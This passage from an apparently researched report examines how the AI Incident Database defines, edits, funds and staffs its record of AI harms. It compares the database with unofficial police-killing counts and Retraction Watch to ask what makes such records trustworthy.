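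Atherton and McGregor used generative AI to help research and draft the guide, and say they reviewed the result. Checks like theirs work only if people carry them out. Sullivan & Cromwell filed the motion even though it had told its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", made them complete two training modules before they could use AI, and tracked who had finished.

### Ambiguities that rules do not remove

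In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton, McGregor and two colleagues searched the database, which then held a little over 750 incidents, for cases that were hard to handle under its editing rules. They found four recurring kinds of problem, which often overlap.

Editors can find it hard to decide when an incident began and ended. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and just as hard to decide when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. An editor could reasonably record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. The current rules would date the case to the earliest documented discriminatory decision, which makes the record easier to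 sort but doesn't settle how long the harm lasted.

Repeated failures are hard to record even when editors can list them as variants. Reports on self-driving car crashes often group many accidents involving the same model, without the technical details needed to tell them apart. A popular chatbot can mislead thousands of people in nearly the same way, and most of them will never report it.

Harm to society as a whole is even harder to classify. In the database's Incident 348, YouTube reportedly recommended videos alleging election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues could not point to a viewer who was clearly harmed, but at that time the editors chose to record such cases as incidents. Under the stricter Version 2, editors should treat a report that describes a statistical pattern and no identifiable events as an issue rather than an incident,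 so Incident 348 might not qualify today. Atherton and McGregor also want any large clean-up of old records to be a planned project, so entries made under different rules can remain in the database together for years.

Mengesha and colleagues found such a mixture when they searched for cases of chatbots and self-harm. Of their 12 matches for 2025, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite accounts, including one based on an American Psychological Association warning about chatbots on Character.AI. They estimated that the 12 entries together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, so anyone who uses the entries as counts needs to read them first.

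The last difficulty is missing facts. Journalists may not know which model a company used or how many people it affected. In some cases the company doesn't know either, because it kept no logs or somebody destroyed them. Paeth and colleagues expect mandatory reporting to have the same problem. Causation is also hard to establish, because the but-for test depends on what would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe.

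### How taxonomies deal with doubt

A basic incident record has little room for doubts of this kind. Trained readers record much of this uncertainty later, when they classify incidents using taxonomies, or sets of categories. Paeth and colleagues examined two such taxonomies.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed a classification scheme to describe harm. It distinguishes tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. It also separates harm that has happened from near misses and issues. Readers who applied the scheme to 214 incidents often disagreed, so the designers revised the definitions and examples and added questions about the setting of each event. Disagreement fell but did not disappear, partly because people from different backgrounds see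 harm differently. It was also often impossible to tell whether intangible harm had occurred or only might have.

The other taxonomy, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers causes. A reader notes what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault led to the harm. For each label, the reader copies the passage that supports it, gives a reason, and marks the label "known" or "potential". For the bankruptcy motion, a reader could mark generative AI as the known source of the false citations, because the firm admitted it, but any explanation of why the model invented them would be only potential. An expert with better evidence can later upgrade or withdraw a potential label.

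This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about causes and technical details, but it doesn't help with the extent or severity of harm. It also doesn't fit every incident, since a deepfake that fools voters may involve no technical failure to classify. Readers had applied the taxonomy to 188 incidents, about a quarter of the collection.

The database hosts several taxonomies because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same event differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that none covered every incident by July 2026. They see no harm in having several, since one can describe causes while another describes damage. They worry more about taxonomies becoming outdated. A taxonomy based on the technology of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other", and revising it would make old and new classifications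 hard to compare.

Sidhu and colleagues are more concerned about competing definitions of an incident, because a definition written into law determines who has to report what.

### The same event under three definitions

Suppose a company trains a language model on thousands of novels without asking the authors. The authors find out and protest, but the model has never reproduced a page of their work. The AI Incident Database, the OECD and AIAAIC would probably each treat this case differently.

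For the OECD it is an incident if the copying broke the law. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's definition, which covers the development of AI as well as its use and malfunction. The AI must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
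- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Perset and Aranda give training on proprietary information as an example of harm that can occur before anyone uses the system.

The AI Incident Database would probably leave out a case in which people copied novels to train a model, because no AI output helped to cause the loss. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to call something an AI incident merely because somebody collected data to train AI. If the model later gave customers whole chapters of the novels, its output would be part of the harm and an editor could create a record.

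AIAAIC would probably list it as a controversy, since its repository also covers public disputes. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, requires a sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that becomes public and causes or could cause harm. An earlier wording, quoted in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), did not mention harm. The emphasis on publicity makes more sense given that AIAAIC began in 2019 as a private project to understand the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

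The definitions also differ on near misses. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster who used a cloned voice, the AI Incident Database counts the event as an incident. The OECD counts it as a hazard, assuming the customer came to no other harm. Paeth and colleagues planned to align the database's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but Atherton and McGregor still use "issue". Changing the word would not make the two categories match, because the database would still count near misses as incidents.

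### A broad threshold or a strict one

The best argument for a broad threshold is that researchers can filter out cases they do not want but cannot recover cases that editors rejected. Near misses are also worth recording because they reveal a danger before it hurts anyone. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A strict threshold would also repeat the bias of the news, since it is easier to write about one badly injured person than about a thousand people quietly denied a benefit by an algorithm.

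Strict criteria save editors time. Every record needs sources, a date, tags and later updates, so an editor who spends the morning on chatbot outages has less time for a wrongful arrest. Strict criteria also protect the people and companies named in the records, because being listed in a database of harm is a kind of accusation. Finally, they keep the word "incident" meaningful by excluding events where it is hard to say what went wrong. For example, the OECD's monitor lists an event from 30 October 2026 in which an AI agent chose a gene therapy and guided a robotic injector into the brain of a live mouse. People supervised the procedure, and nobody reported any harm.

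Having both a strict and a permissive category seems better than choosing a single threshold. The database can then include both the bankruptcy motion and the checkpoint cameras without treating them as the same sort of thing. McGregor and colleagues saw another advantage if governments begin to penalise companies that hide incidents. A company could first report a problem as an issue, perhaps in return for a waiver of penalties, and leave the argument over whether it was an incident until later. Companies would be tempted to call everything an issue, so someone would still have to read the reports and reclassify the serious ones as incidents.

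## Who does the work, and who pays for it?

Daniel Atherton usually reads the reports at the AI Incident Database. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a US government workshop, McGregor (2026) thanked an "AIID Editing Team" with one member, Atherton. The database's *About* page lists two incident editors, Atherton and Sean McGregor, the founder.

Atherton also finds most of the articles. Mengesha and colleagues counted 4,932 submissions from 123 named contributors and 934 from people who gave no name. The database's leaderboard credits Atherton with 3,336, which is 57% of all submissions and 68% of the named ones. Khoa Lam, a former staff editor, comes next with 417. The other 121 named contributors submitted fewer than ten each on average. McGregor gave a higher total of 6,173 reports in the talk, but Atherton's submissions would still be more than half of that.

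An editor whose job is to look for follow-up articles will collect many credits, so the leaderboard partly reflects who holds that job. Contributors other than Atherton and Lam still supplied about 36% of the submissions.

The team used to be larger. In July 2022 the Responsible AI Collaborative, the non-profit behind the database, had eight full- and part-time staff in places including Rhode Island, Uruguay and Vietnam, according to *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting* (Schwartz, 2022). Four were engineers and one, Lam, was a database editor. By May 2023 the database had at least four editors, two of them staff and two volunteers. Atherton is the only one of those four still listed as an editor. He took over the regular roundup of new incidents in spring 2024, according to the AI Incident Database's *Blog*. The roundup was monthly then and is now quarterly, though the number of new incidents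 has gone up.

Atherton started as a volunteer in June 2022 and also teaches English at Georgetown University. The *About* page lists him as lead editor but doesn't show whether he draws a salary. McGregor is the Collaborative's executive director and also has a Harvard fellowship and a research post at another AI safety organisation.

AI developers could take on some of this work, as software makers do for CVE, but they have a legal reason not to. McGregor (2026) points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company's honest account of how its product hurt someone can become evidence against it in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly two thousand similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. McGregor had hoped from the start that companies and governments would collect and share incidents, but he writes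 that after eight years this has largely not happened.

### What contributors get out of it

In *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023), four editors explained why they had joined the incident database. Kate Perkins, who worked on responsible AI, read about it in WIRED and liked the idea of preventing repeated harm. Lam drew an interactive timeline to get to know the incidents, and later applied for a job as editor. Janet Schwartz came from IT with a layman's understanding of machine learning and valued what she had learned since. Atherton was already tracking incidents with Patrick Hall, who worked at a law firm specialising in AI, and Hall suggested that they coordinate with the database.

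The article was meant to recruit more editors, so it was unlikely to include complaints. According to the article, half of the active editors had earned the role by submitting many good incident reports.

Researchers have a different motive, because the database gives them material for papers. Students at George Washington University, where Hall now teaches, have published two analyses on the database's blog. Both current editors have also written papers about the database, which probably helps them in their other work.

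Economists have studied Wikipedia's volunteers in much more detail. In *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, Zhang and Zhu (2011) examined China's blocking of Chinese-language Wikipedia in October 2005. Contributors outside mainland China could still edit, but they cut their contributions by 42.8% on average, even though fewer people were left to do the work. Those who seemed to value contact with other users cut back the most. Zhang and Zhu conclude that people contribute partly for the social rewards, which shrink as the group gets smaller.

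If that is right, a record that restricts access to raise money may lose volunteers as well as readers. The effect would probably be weaker at the AI Incident Database, where most contributors only send in a link and have less contact with readers than someone who writes an encyclopaedia article does.

Recognition also encourages volunteers to keep contributing. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017), Jana Gallus randomly chose which of about 4,000 newcomers to German-language Wikipedia would receive an award with no monetary value. Recipients were about 20% more likely to be active the following month, and some of the effect lasted a year. The AI Incident Database also gives medals, but the top three for total submissions are its lead editor, "Anonymous" and a former employee. A note of thanks to someone who has just sent in a second article might do more to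 encourage contributions.

Many volunteers leave for reasons unrelated to the project. *Why Do People Give Up FLOSSing?* (Miller et al., 2019) combined surveys with statistical modelling to study why established contributors leave open-source software. They most often cited a change in their own lives, such as a new job or leaving academia. The people who run the database have not explained why Lam, Perkins and Schwartz stopped editing, but a volunteer project has to expect such turnover and keep recruiting.

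### Why those who gain most can decline to pay

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can easily shut out those who don't pay. A free incident record comes close. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI Incident Database cost $300,000 a year and that 20 companies each gained $50,000 a year from it. Together they would gain $1 million a year, so keeping it going would be well worth the cost. But no company gains enough to cover the cost alone, and each gets its $50,000 whether or not it contributes, so each does best if the others pay.

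Companies spend money to reach the database's readers. McGregor (2026) reports in *Funding the AIID* that a Google search for "incidentdatabase.ai" returned only adverts on the first page. Unlike an advert, which benefits the company that buys it, a donation to the database helps the donor's competitors as much as the donor.

Charging for the data had failed at OSVDB. In January 2026, McGregor chose instead to keep the data free and sell something extra that only sponsors receive.

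### The appeal for sponsors

McGregor published his appeal on 25 January because costs were rising. In November 2025 the site sent out as much data as nearly 80,000 copies of the complete database. In December the traffic exceeded its free hosting allowance, and the bill jumped. The database had over 400,000 active users in 2025, and McGregor wondered whether some of the traffic came from AI agents.

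Automated programs of some kind were probably downloading from the database in November. Even if all of the year's users had visited that month, each would have had to download the equivalent of a fifth of the database to account for the traffic. Images and page code explain some of that, but people reading a few incidents would not normally use so much. Heavy users add to the database's costs, so it is not quite a pure public good.

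The appeal doesn't give the hosting cost in dollars. McGregor also wanted money for adding and labelling incidents, maintaining the code, developing better methods and starting new projects. The editing is probably the hardest of these to secure, because an editor like Atherton is much harder to replace than a server.

McGregor doubted that philanthropy was suited to maintaining a project, and invited any foundation that disagreed to get in touch. He thought the best hope was the governance, risk and compliance industry, which sells companies software and advice for managing risks and following rules. He offered a limited number of these firms a one-year trial. Sponsors would get early and guaranteed access to the data, joint branding and "direct input into the development of the database".

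Trustible (2026), which sells AI governance software, announced that it would lead the first group. Its customers would see the database's incidents in its software and get an alert when a new one involved a model, supplier or use on their list. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a co-founder, said that Trustible's risk categories already drew heavily on the data. So Trustible was already benefiting before it became a sponsor, and could presumably have continued to benefit without paying.

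Trustible promised to have no role in deciding which incidents to record or how to evaluate them. That promise does not cover decisions about what to build next, which leaves room for the "direct input" that McGregor had offered. For example, a sponsor could ask for better information on suppliers because it would suit its customers, while a researcher studying police use of AI might need something else. Nothing suggests that Trustible has misused its position.

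Trustible has also done useful technical work. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes software that writes a short statement of what the AI system in each incident was for, does the same for each system a customer uses, and compares the statements by meaning. An incident in which a coding assistant produced unlicensed code can thus warn a company that uses a different coding assistant. People used to write these statements by hand, which Kornilova and colleagues call slow and speculative. Trustible published the method, so its competitors can copy it.

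Kornilova works for Trustible, and the article appeared on the database's blog. According to the article, Trustible did not pay for it and the database refuses paid articles. But it explains a sponsor's product to the database's readers, which is hard to tell apart from the joint branding that sponsors had been offered.

Trustible appears to be the only named member of the sponsor group. The August article still included a request for donations, and the second part of the funding series that began in January had not yet appeared on the blog. One sponsor is not industry support, but the trial probably runs until early 2027, so it is too soon to call it a failure.

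### Who had paid before

The Partnership on AI helped first. Its staff worked on the early database, and it hired a contractor to collect incidents. McGregor edited as a volunteer. Foundations then gave enough money to hire a team. In March 2022 the AI Incident Database's *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (2022) advertised jobs after a fivefold increase in funding.

The Collaborative's largest grant on public record is $550,000 from the Waking Up Foundation in 2022. This was the largest of the foundation's ten grants that year and about 31% of its giving. Siviq, a website that publishes charities' tax data, lists the author Sam Harris as the foundation's president. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended another $100,000. The Collaborative also won an award from the Mozilla Foundation's technology fund.

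The Waking Up Foundation and Open Philanthropy both described their grants as support for maintaining the database, so foundations have paid for maintenance, although McGregor doubts they are suited to doing so. The difficulty seems to be getting them to keep paying. The Waking Up Foundation spent slightly more than it received in 2022 and had $655,179 left, so it could not have repeated that year's $1,785,000 in grants without new donations.

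In February 2024 the Digital Safety Research Institute took on development of the database's code, while the Collaborative kept control of the data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024). The institute belongs to UL Research Institutes, a non-profit with roots in the product-testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories. All four engineers from the 2022 staff now appear under the institute's name on the *About* page, so it probably took over most of the payroll. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* also lists UL as the employer of McGregor and two co-authors.

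It is less clear how much UL still contributes. The *About* page describes McGregor as a director at the institute, but his biographies from the summer of 2026 don't mention the post. The list of engineers may also be out of date.

Outsiders cannot easily work out what the database costs. Cause IQ's *Responsible AI Collaborative* page shows no revenue, spending or employees for 2023, though this doesn't mean the Collaborative had no money. In a tax filing quoted by Granted AI, another charity data site, the Collaborative explains that it reports all its expenses through the Players Philanthropy Fund. The fund is its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles money for smaller projects. This arrangement spares a small team some paperwork, but a company considering sponsorship would reasonably want to know the total budget and who else contributes.

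### What each kind of money buys

The AI Incident Database has used donations, grants, sponsorship and a host institution. The table compares these sources of support with licensing and government funding, and also draws on the aviation and security records.

| Source of money | What it secures | Whom the record depends on | If the founder leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising and donations | A modest income with few conditions | Readers, and advertisers who want clicks | Donors may stop, especially if they were supporting a person |
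| Host institution | Salaries, servers and administration | The host's managers and their priorities | The host can appoint a successor |
| Data licensing | Income from commercial users | Paying customers, and success in stopping others from copying | A company can carry on, but may drop the free version |
| Sponsorship | Regular income while the data stay free | A few firms that profit from attention to the record's subject | Contracts may continue, but a sponsor can decline to renew |
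| Grants | Enough money at once to hire a team | Foundations and their changing interests | Any remaining money can pay for a handover |
| Government money | The largest and longest contracts | Officials, legislators and one country's politics | The contractor can replace the founder |

Donations leave an editor the most freedom, as Simon Hradecky's Germanwings research showed, but small gifts seldom pay for a second editor.

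A host can provide a salary for that second editor, and the Aviation Safety Network had this kind of security once the Flight Safety Foundation adopted it. The host may also gain influence that readers don't notice. Kristian Hammond, one of the Collaborative's three voting directors, founded a research centre at Northwestern University with funding from Underwriters Laboratories. That isn't improper, and people who care about product safety are likely to meet one another. But money connected with the same organisation has supported both a director's research and much of the database's engineering.

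Licensing is probably the worst choice for a record that relies on volunteers, because restricting access can drive them away. This risk is smaller for a company with paid editors, but the public may then lose access.

Who sponsors the database matters a great deal. An AI developer would have an obvious interest in keeping its own failures out. Compliance firms have nearly the opposite interest, since alarming incidents help them sell their products, an argument McGregor used in his appeal. They might prefer a long list to a carefully edited one. Ten small sponsors would be safer than one large one, because the database could keep running if any one of them left.

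Government can give far more than other funders, as it does for CVE. McGregor doubts that governments will soon spend much on collecting incidents of AI harm. Powerful companies will probably resist a list of injuries because it helps people sue them, whereas a list of security flaws helps them protect their products. He therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents. In June 2026 members of the US Congress introduced a bill, H.R. 9333, that would define a wider range of incidents and prepare for federal reporting. Government money would also be awkward for the editors, because some of the incidents they record involve AI deployed by police forces and welfare agencies.

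### If the founder or the editor leaves

McGregor has already given up some of his power. An older copy of the *About* page lists him as a voting director of the Collaborative. The current page lists him on an "emeritus board" whose members have no role in governance, though he still runs the organisation day to day. The voting directors are Hall, Hammond and Heather Frase, a specialist in testing AI. If McGregor resigned, they could appoint a successor, whereas nobody has that authority at the Aviation Herald.

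The executive director has changed before. Neama Dadkhahnikoo, a longtime volunteer, took the post in 2022 while working as a product manager at Google, and Scott Cambo held it later. It then returned to McGregor, who also writes the funding appeals and gives potential sponsors his own email address. The board has the formal power to replace him, but a successor would have to win over the funders again.

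Losing Atherton, who makes more than half of all submissions, would probably do more immediate damage. Programmers use the term "truck factor" for the number of people whose sudden departure would leave a project in serious trouble, and the database's truck factor is arguably one.

Open source software gives some idea of how often a project survives losing its main contributors. *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (Avelino and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub and found 315 that had lost their core developers. New core developers rescued 128 of these, or 41%. Most of them stepped in because they used the software themselves. Their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code.

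The AI Incident Database should be easier to hand over than an abandoned software project, because its board can give a new editor access. Its users include companies that could afford to pay an editor, if they could agree on which of them should. The new editor would have the written rules and the complete data from the first day, but would still need time to learn the collection well enough to recognise when a new lawsuit concerns an incident already recorded.

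## What makes an unofficial record trustworthy?

An unofficial record deserves trust if its entries are accurate and it includes most of the cases it sets out to cover. Outsiders can judge this only if the editors let them check. A good reputation shows that people trust a record, but they may trust one that is wrong. The next editor of the AI Incident Database will inherit its reputation along with its files. The Aviation Herald had earned its readers' trust with years of routine incident reports, but those reports were little evidence of whether its editor was right about Germanwings.

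### What quotation by the press proves

News organisations often quote unofficial records. A reporter on a deadline may choose a record because it is free, quick to search and the only one available, though readers may assume that the reporter has checked it.

Campaign Zero, a group that campaigns against police violence, runs Mapping Police Violence, for example, a database of people killed by police in the United States. In January 2026 the Californian news site Davis Vanguard drew on it for an article, *Mapping Police Violence* (2026), whose headline called 2025 the deadliest year since 2013. But Campaign Zero's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026) gives 1,314 deaths for 2025, fewer than the 1,383 it gives for 2024. It isn't clear where the headline came from, and the figures may have changed before Campaign Zero updated its report in February. Either way, a reader who trusted the headline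 because it cited a well-known database would have been misled.

Wide use is still some evidence that a record is accurate, because people who depend on it have a reason to complain about its mistakes, as SQLite's founder did about the invented CVEs. But users can be inattentive, as OSVDB's were when its updates stopped. Quotation is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, though it becomes stronger if users report errors and the editors publish the corrections.

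### What an outsider can check

Six features make a record easier to check, and each leaves some errors undetected.

| Feature | What it helps to catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Visible sources | Details that an editor misread or made up | False statements in the source itself |
| Stated rules | Cases that do not belong, and differences in scope between two records | Cases that nobody found |
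| Stable identifiers | Confusion between similar events, and double counting when records are combined | One event that editors entered twice under different numbers |
| Open corrections | Quiet rewriting, and old copies that are now wrong | Errors that nobody has reported |
| Declared interests | Slanted selection or wording, because readers know what to look for | Honest mistakes, and biases the editors do not recognise |
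| Admitted gaps | The assumption that a missing case never happened | Gaps the editors do not know about |

Verrey (2025), in *DM-FS*, shows how much visible sources matter. Verrey, a criminologist at Cambridge, combined three unofficial lists of people shot dead by US police between 2015 and 2020, from Mapping Police Violence, the Washington Post and Fatal Encounters, which the journalist Brian Burghart founded. When the lists disagreed about a person's age, race, date of death or other details, Verrey consulted news articles and the lists' own sources to decide which was wrong. Verrey counted 3,944 errors and attributed 2,207 to the Post, 903 to Fatal Encounters and 834 to Mapping Police Violence.

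The Post had far more reporters than either rival and may not have been the least careful. It came last partly because it did not publish its sources, so Verrey could not see where its details came from and often sided with the other two. Another 907 of its errors concerned the city of death, many of them because it had given the county instead.

Of the 7,105 people in the combined data, 5,231 were on all three lists. Different rules about what to include also explain some of the differences. The Post, for example, left out shootings by off-duty officers, while the other two included them. A researcher who knows the rules can adjust for them, but Verrey could not tell how many of the remaining gaps were simple omissions.

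Stable identifiers are most useful for combining several records. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) joined entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor that shared an AI Incident Database number or a link to the same article. Links are less reliable than numbers because one article may describe several unrelated incidents, so the researchers had to split some of the groups again. Neither method joins two entries about the same event if they cite different articles and don't share a number.

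Campaign Zero openly wants to end police violence, so a sceptical reader might suspect it of counting doubtful cases. The reader can check this by opening the sources. The group also announced a 5% fall in killings for 2025, which is somewhat reassuring because it does not obviously help its campaign. The people who run the AI Incident Database have a different interest, because they have written much of the research about it. Mengesha and colleagues, for instance, list Sean McGregor's position at the database's parent organisation on the first page of their paper. This doesn't make their findings wrong, but it is a reason to want some independent studies. Readers should also know about the interests of sponsors such as Trustible.

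Campaign Zero says its database covers every "publicized" police killing, so it may miss others. Its staff also record a person's race as unknown if they cannot reasonably confirm it, according to Axios' *New data show deadly police encounters hit decade-high in 2024* (2025). The group says it covers 92% of all police killings since 2013. Readers can test that figure only by comparing the database with another list, because the entries don't show how many deaths are missing.

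### Official and unofficial counts of police killings

The federal government's lists were much less complete. In 2003 the Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the US Department of Justice, began collecting reports of deaths during arrest. It relied on police agencies to report voluntarily through a coordinator in each state. By 2009 several states, including Georgia and Maryland, had still not taken part.

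In October 2015 the bureau published *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, by Banks, Couzens and Planty, which compared the bureau's list with the FBI's separate list for 2003 to 2009 and 2011. It estimated that police had killed at least 7,427 people in those eight years. The bureau had recorded 3,620 of them, or 49%, and the FBI 3,385, or 46%. Another 2,103, or 28%, were on neither list.

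Even these figures overstated the bureau's coverage, because they rested on the assumption that agencies that reported nothing had no deaths. If those agencies killed people at the same rate as the others, the total would be 9,937 deaths, of which the bureau recorded only 36%. Its coverage improved once staff began to look for cases themselves with web searches and Google Alerts, much as volunteers did. By 2011 the programme captured 69% of the estimated deaths.

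Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, tested The Counted, an unofficial database that the Guardian compiled mostly from local news, by matching its 2015 entries with official death certificates. They first removed 60 of its 1,146 deaths because these did not fit the official definition of a killing by police. Most of the 60 were traffic accidents or deaths in custody without a clear cause.

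| | Certificate records a police killing | Certificate does not |
|---|---|---|
| In The Counted | 487 | 599 |
| Not in The Counted | 36 | About 44 (estimated) |

The researchers estimated the last number with a method called capture-recapture, which biologists also use to count animals. The certificates identified 487 + 36 = 523 police killings, and The Counted had 487 of these, or 93.1%. If it was just as good at finding the killings that the certificates missed, then its 1,086 deaths were 93.1% of the true total:

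1,086 ÷ 0.931 ≈ 1,166

So The Counted had found about 93% of the deaths and the certificates about 45%.

This calculation assumes that being on one list does not affect a death's chance of being on the other. That is doubtful, because reporters and coroners both get information from the police. If the police conceal a death, both lists may miss it and the estimated total will be too low. Feldman and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with a very strong link between the lists, based on a study of killings in Syria. The Counted's share fell only to 88%.

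The government usually had a death certificate for the police killings it missed, but the certificate did not identify them as police killings, most often because the coroner or medical examiner had failed to mention the police. Of the 991 deaths the researchers could match, the official data classed 471 as assaults. The official data misclassified every one of the Oklahoma deaths. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* points to a conflict of interest in such official records, since the state responsible for the violence also reports it.

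High coverage does not guarantee that each entry is right. Banks, Ruddle and colleagues describe how the bureau tested this when it redesigned its programme, in *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Redesign Study, 2015–16*. Its staff searched the news for deaths, compared the results with five unofficial lists, and then asked police agencies and coroners about 379 deaths from the summer of 2015. The police, the coroner or both confirmed 79% of them. For two, both replied that the person was still alive.

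Those two were plain errors, but most of the other unconfirmed deaths were probably real. A quarter of the agencies did not respond, and the official answers often conflicted. Agencies denied 60 deaths, but other agencies confirmed 32 of them. The agencies also reported 48 deaths that the news search had missed, and the researchers could find no news coverage of 34 of these. A chronicle that relies on the press will miss such deaths however careful its editors are. The bureau's later pilot study found that public sources alone identified most killings by police, while agencies were more useful for suicides, accidents and natural deaths.

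Agreement between unofficial lists is weaker evidence of accuracy when one list has been checked against the other. At Mapping Police Violence, two researchers independently extract the details of each death and then resolve their differences, according to *Heightened risk of fatal police violence in and around reservations* (Schwartz, Rocha Beardall and Jahn, 2026). But *Who are the “police” in “police violence”?* notes that the project's staff also checked their data against the Washington Post's. If both lists give the same age for someone, one may have taken it from the other.

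The unofficial counts are still needed. Stateline's *Fatal police violence may have declined for the first time in years* reported in 2026 that the United States had no comprehensive federal database of police use of force. But an unofficial record can outperform the government's for a decade and then end, as the Post's did when the paper stopped updating its list in 2025.

### How well have researchers tested AI incident databases?

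Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of an AI incident database. Researchers who use these databases check their own work, but readers can learn little about the editors' work from those checks.

Popchanovska and colleagues had two people label how organisations responded to AI failures in 300 records. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels both labellers chose by the number that either chose. The two people scored 0.66 with each other, while a language model scored 0.76 with one and 0.81 with the other. For one rare type of response, protection against conflicts of interest, the two people agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. The researchers warn that agreement does not prove the labels correct. They also tested only the labelling, so a response their software failed to extract would not have lowered the scores.

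*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) did something similar for 1,331 incidents involving children. Two people independently classified 150 of them. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the AI had failed, probably because news articles describe injuries better than software.

*RiskNet* (2026) came closer to testing the databases themselves. Its researchers merged the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and removed overlapping entries, first with software and then by hand, which left 6,124 reports about 1,752 incidents. But they treated the databases' own groupings as the correct answers when scoring automatic methods. If an editor had wrongly filed two lawsuits under one incident, a program that correctly separated them would have received a lower score.

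*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* recommends regular audits for misclassified entries and cases that do not meet a database's criteria. It notes that three incidents it cites as examples might not count as AI incidents under some definitions. An accuracy audit could be small. Two people from outside the database could check a few hundred randomly chosen records against their sources, looking at the date, the harm and the evidence that AI was involved.

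Coverage of AI failures would be much harder to measure than coverage of police killings was. Almost every death produces a certificate, and local newspapers rarely ignore a police shooting. AI harm produces no equivalent record, and the main databases all depend heavily on the press. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases both missed. If researchers applied it to two of these databases, their shared reliance on the press would probably make both look more complete than they are.

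### How Retraction Watch earned its authority

Two journalists, Adam Marcus and Ivan Oransky, started the blog Retraction Watch in 2010 to report on scientific papers that journals had retracted, or formally withdrawn, because of serious errors or misconduct. Publishers are supposed to announce retractions so that other researchers can stop relying on the papers. But according to Science Editor, publishers do not consistently announce them in a form that software can read, so library catalogues and search tools can still present a retracted paper as sound.

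The blog's parent charity, the Center for Scientific Integrity, launched a database of retractions in 2018. It held about 43,000 by September 2023, according to LSE's *Making retraction data freely accessible* (2023). A typical entry identifies the paper and the retraction notice, and gives the reasons for the retraction from a fixed list. Entries are fairly easy to check because readers can open the publisher's public notice. The notice shows that a journal withdrew the paper, which is a much safer claim than that the author cheated. The blog's reporters investigate the harder question of what went wrong.

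In September 2023 Crossref (2023) announced that it had acquired the Retraction Watch database and made it free. Crossref is a non-profit organisation that registers permanent identifiers for research papers. It has more than 19,000 members, including publishers, and software queries its data over a billion times a month. Retraction Watch continues to add the entries. The deal gave its work a more secure future, according to Information Today's *Crossref acquired Retraction Watch data to open it for the scientific community*. Until then Retraction Watch, a charity, had depended largely on foundation grants and donations, and it still asks readers for money.

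Crossref's decision to acquire the database is better evidence of quality than a newspaper mention, because Crossref already received retraction notices from publishers and knew how incomplete they were. Convenience must have played a part too, since acquiring a finished database was easier than making thousands of publishers report properly.

The deal also created a possible conflict of interest, because some of Crossref's members are publishers whose failures Retraction Watch exposes. But Crossref acquired only the database, and the blog has continued to criticise publishers. In November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) linked to a story about a Springer Nature journal that had not updated a flawed article after a year.

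Retraction Watch has also faced legal pressure. In 2013 its web host removed ten posts about Anil Potti, a cancer researcher with retracted papers, after another website claimed copyright in them. That website had copied the posts from Retraction Watch. The host later restored them.

### Defamation, privacy and takedown claims

A false copyright claim works because American law protects web hosts from liability if they promptly remove material that someone complains about. The writer can object, and the host can then put the material back unless the complainant sues, but this usually takes at least ten working days. Letting the public download an incident database helps, because a complaint to one host can't erase the copies that other people already have.

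Defamation claims are more dangerous because they can be very expensive even when they fail. Global Plasma Solutions, a maker of air purifiers, sued Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, in 2022 after Elsevier declined to retract a study of the company's technology. The judge ended the case only in October 2026, after deciding that the company's evidence was too weak for a trial (Retraction Watch, *Federal U.S. judge tosses $1 billion defamation lawsuit against Elsevier*, 2026).

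Publishers can also be sued for retracting papers. In 2024 ten researchers sued Sage over the retraction of three of their papers on the abortion drug mifepristone, according to Retraction Watch's *Lawsuit over retraction of abortion pill papers heads toward arbitration decision* (2026). Elsevier and Sage can afford years of litigation, but someone like Simon Hradecky, whom Ryanair threatened over readers' comments, probably can't.

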